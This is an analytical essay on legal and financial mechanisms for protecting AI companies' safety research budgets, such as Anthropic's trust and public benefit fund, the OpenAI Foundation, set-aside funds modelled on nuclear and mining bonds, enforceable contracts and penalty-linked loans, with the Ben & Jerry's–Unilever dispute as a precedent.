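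In its prospectus, as quoted by KSL, Anthropic defends its provisions for changing the structure as a way to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Trustees choose their own successors, so without such provisions a group that became incompetent or corrupt could control most of the board forever. An override that needs the support of both founders and employees is a reasonable safeguard, but they could also use it against good trustees who have made an expensive decision.

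### A new chief executive halves safety compute

Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for compute and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months, according to The Tech Portal. Suppose all seven founders are still in Founder LLC, and the board has hired a chief executive from outside. She decides to halve safety compute and sell the freed capacity to customers.

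If safety research gets about 4 percent of Anthropic's compute, as estimated earlier, this would have freed about $180 million of compute in the first half of 2026. She could have sold the output of that compute for about $1.2 billion, based on the revenue the company then earned for each dollar it spent on serving customers.

The trustees might not find out about a cut to safety compute for months. Morley and colleagues describe a right to advance notice of certain key board actions that may materially affect the company's business or organization. But the chief executive may not need a board vote to move chips between teams, and a cut equal to 2 percent of total compute would be easy to miss in a summary prepared for directors.

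The trustees' best source of information is probably the directors they elected. Delaware law lets directors inspect company records for any purpose reasonably related to their job. According to KSL, Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Either could ask for the allocation, but they would have to think of asking, and confidentiality rules might limit what they could tell the trustees.

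Even once the trustees knew, they could not order the chief executive to return the chips. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus expressly denies them authority over daily management and strategy. They also cannot dismiss her themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They can advise the board and replace the four Class T directors.

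The trustees' four directors can outvote the other three to restore the budget or dismiss the chief executive, but only if all four agree. If one of them joins the three directors elected by the founders in siding with the chief executive, she wins by four to three. The trustees would then have to replace the dissenter. The new director would owe a fiduciary duty to the company, so could not simply promise the trustees a vote. The new director would have to look at the evidence and might conclude that the cut was right.

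By default, Delaware law lets stockholders with enough votes act by written consent instead of holding a meeting. If Anthropic's charter preserves that rule for the Class T share, the trustees could remove a director on the day they agreed to. Finding a good replacement would take longer. If the trustees heard about the cut after three months, took a month to agree on a response and spent two more recruiting directors, the safety team would have gone six months with half its chips before the new board voted.

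A warning from the trustees might be enough. Most directors would rather restore 2 percent of compute than lose their seats in public, and a chief executive who knew this might never cut it. But the warning works only if she believes the trustees would replace the directors.

The founders could support either side. They could not use their 50.1 percent to remove the Class T directors, because the Class F share doesn't vote on those seats. But they could fill the other three seats with the chief executive's supporters, or ask the employees to help them overrule the Trust. The trustees would be in a weaker position if the chief executive were a founder, as Dario Amodei is now, because a founder would have a vote and close allies in Founder LLC.

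Whether the trustees would act is harder to judge. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, said in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report, that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly". She was discussing the company's public mission in general, but her point also applies to the trustees, who would risk a public fight over a technical budget at a newly listed company if they acted.

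Mowshowitz doubts that the four trustees have the right background for the job, and describes the Trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Their careers in global health, national security, economics and physics support his view. They could understand an auditor's report that safety compute had fallen by half, but they would have more trouble spotting the cut if the chief executive had relabelled some post-training as safety and reported no fall. An AI safety researcher in the empty fifth seat would help.

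The Trust may be more useful against a sudden change of ownership than against a quiet cut, partly because trustees can't overlook a takeover bid. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that directors of an ordinary company might have had to sell Twitter to Elon Musk even if they distrusted him, because he had offered so much. Public benefit status is meant to free directors from that pressure, and a Delaware judge ruled in 2026 that such companies need not get the highest reasonable price when they are sold, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* (2026). The ruling lets directors refuse a buyer who would close the safety team, and the Trust can elect directors willing to refuse.

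### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI uses a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, in place of a trust. When the company restructured in October 2025, the Foundation received the power to appoint every director of OpenAI Group, the for-profit company that runs the business, and to replace them at any time. This is more power than Anthropic's trustees have, since they control four of seven board seats.

On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's charter also requires its directors to consider only the company's mission and not shareholders' interests, according to CNA. Anthropic's directors have to balance the two.

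If a new chief executive of OpenAI halved safety compute, she would probably deny that this rule applied. She could call the cut a budget decision rather than a safety issue. She could also argue that the cut served the mission, because the charter, as CNA quotes it, counts doing or funding AI research among the ways to make artificial general intelligence benefit everyone, and capability research is AI research. But if she defended the cut by pointing to revenue, a director who disagreed would have a good answer.

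The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired at the time of the restructuring. The committee oversees safety practices across the company and can require changes, including halting a model's release. Because it reviews safety work directly, it would be more likely than Anthropic's trustees to notice the cut early, perhaps when a team could not finish its tests.

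The committee could then delay the next model until the tests were done, and the chief executive might well provide the compute for them. But this would mainly protect work that a release depends on. She could still take compute from research that might not produce results for years, because the committee would have no release to delay in response. OpenAI had already moved away from such research when it disbanded the Superalignment team.

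In theory, the Foundation could quickly replace the Group's directors. In October 2025, however, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board. If the Group's board had approved the cut, the Foundation's directors would have had to overrule a decision they had just made. Anthropic's trustees and directors are mostly different people, so the trustees can more easily disagree with the directors. The Foundation could get the same benefit if most of its directors did not serve on the Group's board.

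No stockholder can outvote the Foundation's board on its own membership, although state attorneys general supervise the Foundation as a charity. But in November 2023, a staff revolt forced the nonprofit's board to take Altman back despite the board's formal power. Anthropic's trustees could face the same pressure. Employees there can resign as well as vote their Class E shares, and removing a chief executive who was popular with them could badly damage the company.

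### Giving the trustees a figure

Neither structure fixes any amount of safety spending, so the trustees or the Foundation could accept a cut from 4 percent of compute to 2 percent, or to nothing, without breaking a budget rule.

It is also hard to tell whether leaders have kept a promise that doesn't include a number. On the day Anthropic listed, Amodei promised to keep investing in safety research and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Trustees who wanted to hold his successor to that promise would first need to know how much the company was investing when he made it.

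A company could solve this while keeping the flexibility that makes a trust attractive. Its charter could require management to send the trustees the audited safety share every quarter and to tell them in advance about any planned cut of more than a tenth. Directors could still change the budget, but the trustees could question them before any chips were reassigned. If the company also wanted a floor, the trust would be well suited to hold the Series G share described earlier, because its trustees are independent of management and have no financial reason to sell their consent.

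## Money and compute placed outside management's control

A set-aside transfers money, shares or compute in advance to a holder that must use it for a stated purpose. The commitment then doesn't depend on a trustee using a veto or on directors approving a budget every year. For example, if a developer has already given $5 billion to an independent trust for safety research, a later board has no pending payment to cancel, even if it regrets the gift.

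### Handing over the assets

The company has to complete the transfer, because courts often refuse to enforce a bare promise to make a gift. Delaware's corporation law lets companies donate to charitable, scientific and educational causes. In *Theodora Holding v. Henderson* (1969), the Court of Chancery held that such a gift must be reasonable in size. The gift in that case was worth about half a million dollars, so the ruling offers little guidance on gifts of billions. A public benefit corporation could defend a large gift more easily than an ordinary company if the money served the purpose in its charter.

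The trust's founding document must then specify what the trustees may fund, who replaces them and whether anyone can change the terms. If the company can revoke the trust or dismiss its trustees, a new chief executive could use either power to get the money back. If the trust is charitable, the state attorney general can sue trustees who misuse the money, but few attorneys general have the staff to check whether a research grant went to safety. The document could also give a university or research charity the right to sue the trustees.

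Trustees also need a rule for releasing the money. Suppose they pay $1 billion a year to the company's safety team. Management can then cut its own safety spending by $1 billion, which leaves the team no better off. The trustees can avoid this by funding researchers elsewhere. They could also pay the company only while its audited safety share stays above some level. But if management cut the share anyway, the trustees would have to either withhold their money, which would hurt the research further, or pay despite the cut.

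A completed transfer usually survives the company's bankruptcy, because creditors have no claim on property that belongs to someone else. The main exception is that federal bankruptcy law lets a court recover gifts the company made in the two years before the bankruptcy if the company was insolvent at the time or the gift left it with unreasonably little capital. State laws often extend this period to four years. Congress exempted many charitable gifts by individuals from this rule, but not gifts by companies.

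Creditors might well try this against an AI developer. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic had an operating margin of minus 3 percent in its latest quarter. The company also still has to pay for the purchases and leases described earlier. If it gave away tens of billions and then failed, the trustees could expect a lawsuit. The safest time to make a large gift is when the company has plenty of cash, such as just after a share offering.

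### Nuclear plants and mines

Governments already require companies to set money aside if they will face a large bill after their revenue stops. The owner of a nuclear plant, for example, has to dismantle it and dispose of the radioactive parts after it closes and no longer earns anything. An owner without a fund could go bankrupt and leave taxpayers to pay.

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets the minimum amount. For a large reactor of the most common type, its formula starts with $105 million in 1986 prices and multiplies this by

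0.65 × L + 0.13 × E + 0.22 × B

where L, E and B are today's costs of labor, energy and waste burial as multiples of their 1986 levels. If labor costs had tripled, energy costs had doubled and burial costs had risen tenfold, the multiplier would be 4.41 and the minimum about $463 million.

Most nuclear plant owners pay into a trust over the life of the plant and report the balance to the NRC at least every two years. The account must be outside the control of the owner and its subsidiaries and affiliates. Where the state doesn't regulate a plant's prices, the trustee also cannot invest in the owner's own shares or debt. The owner can spend up to 3 percent of the minimum amount on planning, and a further 20 percent once the plant has closed and the NRC has had the owner's plan for 90 days. To spend more, the owner must submit a detailed cost estimate for the site.

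These funds have still fallen short, often because the estimates were too low. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, compared the NRC's formula with owners' detailed estimates for 12 reactors. For five of them, the formula covered 57 to 76 percent of the estimated cost. In Britain, the estimated cost of dismantling one group of nuclear stations nearly doubled in about fifteen years, and the government put £5.1 billion into their fund in 2020. Investment losses can also leave a fund short. After the 2008 financial crisis, the NRC asked the owners of more than twenty plants how they would make up apparent shortfalls.

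The right size for a safety fund would be even harder to estimate, because nobody can draw up a detailed budget for making AI safe. But a drafter could copy the nuclear formula's automatic updates. If a developer's required contribution rose with its total compute, the fund would grow without a new decision by management.

American coal mines mostly use bonds instead of funds. Under a 1977 federal law, the regulator sets the bond amount before mining starts, based on what it would cost the regulator to restore the land if the company didn't. The regulator adjusts the amount as the mine grows or costs change. The mining company usually buys the bond from a surety, an insurer that pays if the company fails to restore the land. The regulator can release 60 percent of the bond once the company has refilled and regraded the site. It releases the rest as vegetation returns, which takes at least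 five years.

Some regulators also accepted self-bonds, which a company backs with only its own finances. In 2015 and 2016, three of the largest American coal companies, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, went bankrupt with more than $2 billion in combined self-bonds. They replaced most of these with outside guarantees as they reorganized, so taxpayers avoided most of the potential cost. But during the bankruptcies, the regulators had no separate assets to collect. Outside guarantees can also be too small. When the owner of Colorado's Summitville gold mine went bankrupt in 1992, the state held less than $10 million in security for a cleanup that cost well over $100 million.

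A bond could cover one year of safety research at a time, since the research has no finished state at which a regulator could release the bond. A developer would promise a set amount of safety compute for the year and buy a bond for its cost. If the auditor found a shortfall, the surety would pay the cost of the shortfall to an independent research trust. A new chief executive who talked about cutting safety would probably face a higher premium the next year, because the surety would have more reason to doubt the developer's promise. But she could decline to renew the bond unless something required her to.

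### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic has announced the largest new fund of this general kind, but its structure is closer to a self-bond than to a nuclear trust. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), published on October 18, Anthropic committed 5 percent of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's board may add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value. Faisal's *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (2026) relays TechCrunch's reporting that the 5 percent comes to about 847 million Class N shares. They would be worth roughly $80 billion at $95 each.

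The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose this form over a charity "to give adjustability between different forms of giving". The New Indian Express's *From Carnegie to Claude* notes that a nonprofit foundation would have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year and file public tax returns. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, told the newspaper the trade-off is that "decision-making stays with the company and transparency is voluntary".

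This makes the fund easy to undo. When a subsidiary holds its parent company's shares, those shares have no outside owner, and accountants treat them much like shares the parent has bought back. Until the fund gives shares or money to someone else, Anthropic still controls them. Unless the fund's documents prevent it, a later board could appoint new managers, change the fund's purposes, or close it and take the shares back. If Anthropic went bankrupt, its creditors could claim the fund along with its other assets, though by then Anthropic's shares would probably be worth little.

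Anthropic could fix much of this without turning the fund into a charity. Delaware law lets a limited liability company's founding agreement give outsiders rights and require their consent to any amendment. The fund's agreement could require the Long-Term Benefit Trust's consent before anyone changes the fund's purposes, dissolves it or returns its shares to Anthropic. The fund could still choose between grants, direct payments and other kinds of giving. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that Anthropic promised further details of the fund's governance in the coming months, so there is still time to add such a clause.

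The additions are weaker than the original 5 percent because they are at the board's discretion, and a new board can decline to add shares after every rise in value. The announcement also leaves unclear whether each 50 percent rise is calculated on the company's value at the previous step or on the original baseline. The second step comes at 2.25 times the baseline on the first reading and at twice the baseline on the second, so a doubling in value triggers one step or two. The gap between the readings widens as the company grows. The table assumes that the board approves every addition.

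| Company's value, as a multiple of the baseline | Fund's stake if rises compound | Fund's stake if rises are measured from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7% | 7% |
| 2 | 7% | 9% |
| 3 | 9% | 13% |
| 5 | 11% | 21% |
| 10 | 15% | 41% |

UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, also relaying TechCrunch, gives the baseline as the offering price of $83 a share and the next threshold as about $124.50, which is consistent with both readings. The threshold after that would be $166 if Anthropic measures each 50% increase from the baseline, or $186.75 if it compounds the increases.

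The commitment was also subject to stockholder approval, Sultan and Shah reported for Reuters. Approval would make it harder for stockholders to challenge the fund later, but it would not stop a board from closing the fund. Requiring a stockholder vote to close the fund would protect it much more, though the founders could probably decide that vote alone while they hold 50.1 percent of general votes.

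Reports published since the listing disagree on whether the fund has received its shares. UA.News wrote that it had, while AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) still described the 5 percent as something Anthropic planned to dedicate. Faisal reports that none of the money has gone to charity yet.

### Whether the fund is for safety research

Anthropic's examples of uses for the fund are large donations to nonprofits, payments to particular groups of people and help for workers displaced by AI. They don't include safety research. The company says it keeps safety and interpretability research in-house because that work has commercial value as well as a public benefit. The only limit it has announced is that the fund's shares won't pay for lobbying or political giving, so the fund could support outside safety research, but nothing so far requires it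 to.

Anthropic's reasoning makes some sense for research that helps sell its products. But a new chief executive would be most likely to cut the research with the least commercial value, such as work on dangers that may not appear for several years. By the same reasoning, that research belongs in the fund more than in the company. Anthropic has not promised it a share of the fund's resources or of the company's own.

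More money for safety might come from Anthropic's employees. The company matches the shares they pledge to charities, at three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones, according to UA.News. It has reserved more than 550 million shares to meet its obligations under pledges employees made before September 30. TechCrunch estimated that employees may have pledged about $23 billion and that the company's match could reach about $53 billion. TechCrunch's interviews suggested that much of this would go to AI safety research and to organizations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money where it does the most good.

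Once those shares reach an independent charity, no future Anthropic board can recover them. In that respect the matching program is a better set-aside than the Public Benefit Fund, although employees choose the causes and don't have to choose safety. Some shares will go into donor-advised funds, accounts from which a sponsoring charity makes grants on the donor's advice, and may stay there for years. AsiaOne reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027.

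### The OpenAI Foundation's stake

The OpenAI Foundation is a separate nonprofit that controls the OpenAI business, so the business cannot take back the Foundation's assets by dissolving it, as it could with a subsidiary. The Foundation held 26 percent of OpenAI when the company restructured in October 2025, a stake then worth about $130 billion, according to The New Indian Express. It also received a warrant, a right to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after fifteen years. The Foundation already holds this warrant, whereas Anthropic's fund depends on a later board choosing to grant its extra shares.

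At the time of the restructuring, the Foundation pledged $25 billion, about 19 percent of the stake's value, to curing diseases and to what OpenAI calls AI resilience, meaning technical work to protect society from the risks of AI. The announcement set no deadline and did not divide the sum between the two purposes, so the Foundation could spend nearly all of it on curing diseases and still fulfill the pledge.

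The Foundation's first large round of grants, in December 2025, gave $40.5 million to 208 community nonprofits. The grants supported causes such as teaching people about AI and widening economic opportunity, not technical safety research. In March 2026 the Foundation said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year on life sciences, AI's effects on jobs, AI resilience and community programs. At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion would take 25 years to spend. The Foundation could spend much faster if its directors wanted to, since four percent of a $130 billion stake would be $5.2 billion a year.

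The assets are therefore well protected from OpenAI's executives, but they are not reserved for safety research. The Foundation's board overlaps with the company's, so if an outside group applied for a grant to look for dangerous flaws in OpenAI's newest model, some of the people deciding would also be responsible for the model's commercial success. The Foundation could make its money more useful for safety by giving a fixed part of the pledge to a separate trust with its own trustees.

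### How much money would be enough

Suppose a developer wants a fund to pay $1 billion a year for safety research indefinitely. If the trustees can spend 4 percent of the fund each year without running it down, the fund must hold $25 billion. But as the company grows, a fixed payment covers less of its safety share each year. The table assumes $1 billion is the right amount in the first year and the company's total spending grows by 50 percent a year.

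| Years later | Needed for a constant share | Fund pays | Part covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.0 billion | $1 billion | 100% |
| 1 | $1.5 billion | $1 billion | 67% |
| 2 | $2.3 billion | $1 billion | 44% |
| 3 | $3.4 billion | $1 billion | 30% |
| 4 | $5.1 billion | $1 billion | 20% |
| 5 | $7.6 billion | $1 billion | 13% |

After five years, the developer would need a fund of about $190 billion to pay for the same share. Few boards would give away that much in advance, and any that did would have to guess the growth rate.

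The trustees could do better by spending the capital as well as the investment returns. Even with no returns, $25 billion would cover the full constant share for six years and leave about $4 billion. This would suit a founder who thinks the greatest danger will come within a few years, but one who expects the danger to last for decades would have more reason to preserve the capital.

Another way to keep up with growth is to give the fund shares in the company. If Anthropic's fund sold 4 percent of its holding a year at $95 a share, it would have about $3.2 billion to spend, more than four times the earlier estimate of Anthropic's annual safety compute cost. If the share price rose with the company's spending, the payments would roughly keep pace. They would lag a little because the fund would have only 82 percent of its original shares after five years, and the company might have issued new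 shares to others.

Shares are also risky. Anthropic's fell 13 percent on their second day of trading, according to Faisal, which would have taken almost $11 billion off the value of the fund's stake. A fund like this loses money when the company is in trouble, which is also when management is most likely to cut its own safety budget. Trustees whose wealth is all in one AI company also have a reason to avoid research that might delay its next model. The rule against nuclear trusts investing in the plant's owner avoids both problems. A safety trust could start with company shares and sell them over two or three years, keeping some of the early growth without depending on the company indefinitely.

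### Why compute is harder to set aside

A company could also give the trust chips, so that safety researchers wouldn't have to compete for them. But a fixed number of chips shrinks as a share of a growing fleet, as the readings of OpenAI's pledge showed. If a developer gave away 5 percent of its computing power and its fleet grew as in Gan's scenario, the donated chips' computing power would be equal to only about 0.3 percent of the fleet's two years later. The trust would also need a building, electricity and engineers to run the chips, so a gift of chips without money could be close to useless.

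Researchers also need access to models. Much of the most valuable safety work requires the developer's newest ones, and some interpretability research requires their weights. A trust with its own chips could learn a lot from models whose weights are public, but it might miss problems that appear only in more capable systems. The developer could give the trust a copy of its latest weights, but each extra copy increases the risk of theft, and the trust would need a new copy with each release. If the researchers work inside the developer's data centers instead, the developer's managers can delay their computing jobs or withdraw their access.

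Prepaid cloud capacity avoids some of these problems. The trust could pay a cloud company in advance for a fixed amount of computing power each year, on whatever chips are current at the time, but it would then depend on the supplier to honor the agreement. When chips are scarce, the supplier may earn more by selling the same capacity to an AI developer and offering the trust a refund. It might also hesitate to upset a customer as large as Anthropic. The contract would need to prevent the supplier from refunding the money instead of providing the capacity.

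Even a willing supplier could go bankrupt. Bankruptcy law generally lets a bankrupt company abandon contracts that neither side has finished performing, and the trust would then have to claim its money alongside other creditors. The trust could limit this risk by paying the supplier each quarter and keeping the rest of the money in its own account. But holding money doesn't guarantee compute, because prices may rise and larger customers may buy the available chips first.

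A trust should therefore probably hold most of its assets in cash and bonds, and book computing capacity a year or two ahead with more than one supplier. It would also need a contract with the developer for access to the developer's unreleased models, which it can't buy on the open market.

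## Contracts that outsiders can enforce

AI companies already sign compute contracts that bind their future leaders for years. Anthropic, for example, must pay Google at least $114.5 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, so whoever runs Anthropic in 2032 will still have to make those payments. A developer could in principle make a similar seven-year commitment to provide a research institute with compute for safety work.

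Press reports give very different totals for Anthropic's obligations, mainly because they cover different dates and kinds of promise. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reports that an early confidential draft of the prospectus put spending with six partners at $518 billion or more over a decade, about 80 percent of it non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* reports that another draft showed over $600 billion. The first public filing left the total blank, so journalists calculated their own. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, reported $417 billion in future leases. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* relays a Fortune calculation that added reserved capacity to that figure. MarketWatch reached $807 billion, but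 IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cautions that this total mixes firm commitments with spending that may never happen.

Anthropic later supplied the missing figure, first as the $895.4 billion cited earlier and then as $900.9 billion in its November 10 filing, according to Observer. The later figure is the best total available. About half of it is due by 2030, and it excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in deals without fixed dollar amounts, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

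The contracts are not equally binding, as the terms that Tom's Hardware collected from the first public filing show.

| Supplier | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in rent | Five-year leases | Only after a default |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | To July 2033 | Only if Google commits a material breach and fails to fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a material breach and fails to fix it |
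| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

The SpaceXAI deal has a larger headline figure than Google's and costs about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Once the initial periods end, a new chief executive could leave it for roughly $9 billion, or about three months of payments. A safety contract with a similar exit clause would bind a successor for only three months.

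The Google contract is durable because Google has money at stake, can sue, and would not have to prove a complicated loss. Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted by CNA, reads, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference". Such a contract still depends on the company's ability to pay. Broadcom has disclosed that use of the capacity it supplies depends on Anthropic's "continued commercial success", according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*.

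### Who would enforce a safety share

If Anthropic cut its safety research, no supplier would lose a payment, so a safety contract needs another party with a reason to object to a breach. Each of the likely candidates also has a reason to excuse one.

| Possible enforcer | Incentive to enforce | Temptation to waive |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | A serious accident could wipe out their shares | A faster launch could raise the share price |
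| Lenders | They want the company to survive and repay them | They want fees from its next loan |
| Cloud suppliers | Some build rival models and gain if the developer slows down | They want larger orders |
| Large customers | They need models they can trust | They want the newest model soon and cheaply |
| Insurers | They pay claims when models cause harm | They compete for premiums |
| Employees | Many safety researchers joined to do this work | They own shares and fear dismissal |
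| Independent institute | Its purpose is safety research | It may need the developer's money and models |

Investors and lenders have the most money at risk, but they will mostly enforce a safety share when they think it helps the business. Lucas Wyland Walter, a software executive, told Observer that Anthropic has to persuade investors that safety gives it a commercial edge and won't hold back its growth. An investor persuaded on those grounds would readily waive the commitment for research with no commercial use.

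Large customers can put pressure on an AI company by buying less. Usage-based sales made up 79 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. But these customers have few alternatives. Observer cites an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, that Anthropic and OpenAI together receive 86 percent of business spending on language model APIs. A customer that left one over a safety cut would probably go to the other.

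A cloud supplier's contract could require an AI company to devote an audited share of its resources to safety. But Google, which both supplies Anthropic and competes with it, might enforce the requirement too eagerly, and Anthropic would have good reason not to let a rival inspect its research. Insurers have a different weakness. Because a policy has a maximum payout, an insurer that would lose the full amount in an accident costing ten times the maximum has little financial reason to work harder to prevent one costing a thousand times the maximum.

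Safety researchers are more likely to notice a shortfall than anyone else on the list. A developer could put a compute guarantee in their employment contracts and let them leave with generous severance if it broke the guarantee. This would have given Leike's team at OpenAI a stronger remedy than complaining to Murati. But each researcher would have to risk their career to use it, and the company could buy them out one at a time.

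An independent institute is probably the best main enforcer, provided it does not rely on the developer for income. Someone else should also have the right to sue, in case the institute yields to pressure.

### What a court can order

The usual remedy for breach of contract is damages, which aim to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. Suppose a developer promises an institute that it will run safety experiments in its own data centers, then uses the chips for a product instead. The public may be less safe, but the institute has lost hardly any money, so a court might award it almost nothing.

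The parties can avoid this by agreeing on a sum in advance. American courts generally enforce such a sum if the loss would be hard to calculate and the figure is a reasonable estimate of it. They refuse to enforce a penalty meant to frighten a party into performing, which is a problem for a drafter who wants the sum to deter a breach. English law is more permissive. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court held that an agreed payment is valid unless it is out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest in performance. It upheld an £85 charge against a driver who had overstayed in a free car park, even though the operator had lost nothing.

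Another approach is a take-or-pay contract like Google's, in which the buyer either takes an agreed quantity or pays for it anyway. American courts have often upheld these terms in natural gas contracts on the grounds that payment is another way to perform the contract, not a penalty. A developer could likewise promise either to use a set amount of compute for safety or to pay an institute a stated price for any shortfall.

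The price a contract sets for missing safety compute determines whether a company can profit by cutting it. In the earlier example, halving safety compute at Anthropic freed chips that cost about $180 million over six months and could have brought in about $1.2 billion from customers. If the company had to pay only the cost of the missing compute, it would still gain about $1 billion. To remove that gain, it would have to pay nearly seven times the cost. A judge might consider a payment that large a penalty, so the contract should explain that the price is based on what the developer earns from its chips.

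A court can also order a company to do what it promised, a remedy called specific performance. Twitter asked Delaware's Court of Chancery for such an order in 2022, when Elon Musk tried to abandon his $44 billion purchase of the company, and he completed the deal before the trial. Judges are more reluctant to give orders they would have to supervise for years. An audited quarterly figure would make supervision easier, but the developer could finish a training run long before a trial. The institute would need a temporary order within days, which normally requires showing harm that money could not repair. The contract could state that a shortfall causes such harm, and Delaware courts often accept clauses like this.

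People who did not sign a contract can sometimes enforce it if the parties meant to give them that right. A developer and an institute could name three universities as beneficiaries, each entitled to sue. Under the usual American rule, however, the parties can often change or cancel a beneficiary's rights until the beneficiary has relied on them, agreed to them at a party's request or sued to enforce them. The contract should therefore forbid any change without the beneficiaries' consent.

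### Loans that cost more after a missed target

A loan can impose a penalty without a lawsuit. In a sustainability-linked loan, the interest rate depends on whether the borrower meets a target, such as a cut in emissions. Philips took one of the first in 2017. If an auditor's figures show that the borrower missed the target, the rate rises automatically under the formula in the loan. Bonds can work the same way. The Italian energy company Enel missed an emissions target for 2023 and had to pay an extra quarter of a percentage point in interest on several of its bonds.

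The targets in sustainability-linked bonds have often been too easy and the penalties too small. Julian Kölbel and Adrien-Paul Lambillon, in their 2022 paper *Who Pays for Sustainability?*, found that many companies issuing these bonds saved more through a lower initial interest rate than they stood to lose by missing the target. In *Structural Loopholes in Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, published the same year, Imtiaz Ul Haq and Djeneba Doumbia of the World Bank reported that some issuers set the target date so late that they would pay the higher rate only briefly, or kept the right to repay the bond early. In 2023 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority warned of weak incentives and low ambition in the loan market, and was concerned that banks might accept poor targets to meet their own goals for sustainable lending.

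Anthropic has already agreed to debt terms with a much larger penalty, although the penalty has nothing to do with safety. Under a March 2026 deal, it may issue up to $42 billion in notes to Broadcom to cover lease payments. The interest rate rises from 9 to 13 percent if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. On the full $42 billion, the increase would cost $1.68 billion a year. Sustainability-linked loans often adjust the rate by around a twentieth of a percentage point, which would cost $21 million a year on the same amount.

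If the higher interest rate applied when Anthropic cut its safety share, halving safety compute could still bring in about $2.4 billion a year. A four-point rise would not quite remove that gain, and a rise of nearly six points would be needed. The rise would also have to last as long as the company stayed below its target, and the company would have to be unable to refinance the debt, or a new chief executive could borrow from someone else. Lenders would also need to pass the extra interest to a safety charity, or they would profit from the shortfall they were supposed to discourage.

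### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

For a quarter of a century, Ben & Jerry's, the Vermont ice cream maker, has tested a contract meant to protect a company's mission from new owners. Its founders, Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, did not want to sell. Shareholders pressured them when Unilever offered nearly 25 percent more than the market price, according to The Seattle Times' *$326 million persuades Ben & Jerry's to sell out* (2000). In April 2000, they agreed to a sale with unusual protections in the merger agreement.

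Ben & Jerry's kept its own board, which had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and brand integrity, while Unilever controlled finances and operations. Independent directors held most of the seats and chose their own successors, and section 6.14 of the agreement limited Unilever's power to remove them, as the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026) points out. Food Online (2000) reported that two directors could also sue Unilever at Unilever's expense if it broke the agreement. Few directors could otherwise afford a long case against a multinational.

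The agreement also provided money for charity. According to the company's later accounts, the formula started at about $1.1 million a year and rose with inflation and sales. Much of the money went to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a separate nonprofit that makes grants to other organizations. A formula like this applies automatically and increases payments as the business grows, though the amount was small compared with annual sales of $237 million in 1999 (Unilever 2000).

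The first major lawsuit came after Ben & Jerry's announced in 2021 that it would stop selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories. Unilever responded by selling the Israeli business to its local licensee, which kept selling there. Ben & Jerry's sued in July 2022, arguing that the decision belonged to its board. A federal judge refused to block the sale because he considered the alleged harm too speculative, and the two sides settled that December.

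Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever again in November 2024, accusing it of breaking the settlement by preventing Ben & Jerry's from speaking publicly about the war in Gaza. Ben & Jerry's later added a claim that Unilever had removed the ice cream maker's chief executive without the consultation that the merger agreement required. Unilever denied wrongdoing. In December 2025, while the case continued, Unilever separated its ice cream business into The Magnum Ice Cream Company, keeping 19.9 percent of it. This gave Ben & Jerry's a new owner that had not negotiated the original agreement.

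Magnum introduced new rules for the Ben & Jerry's board, including a term limit that disqualified its chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other long-serving directors. The foundation, which says Magnum also stopped funding it, then won permission to join the lawsuit. Marrow reports in *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* that Magnum told Reuters its changes were "wholly aligned with the merger agreement" and that it remained committed to funding the foundation. Magnum had earlier said that an audit found serious weaknesses in the foundation's controls. The foundation rejects the allegations against Mittal and says Unilever's lawyers arranged the audit during the litigation.

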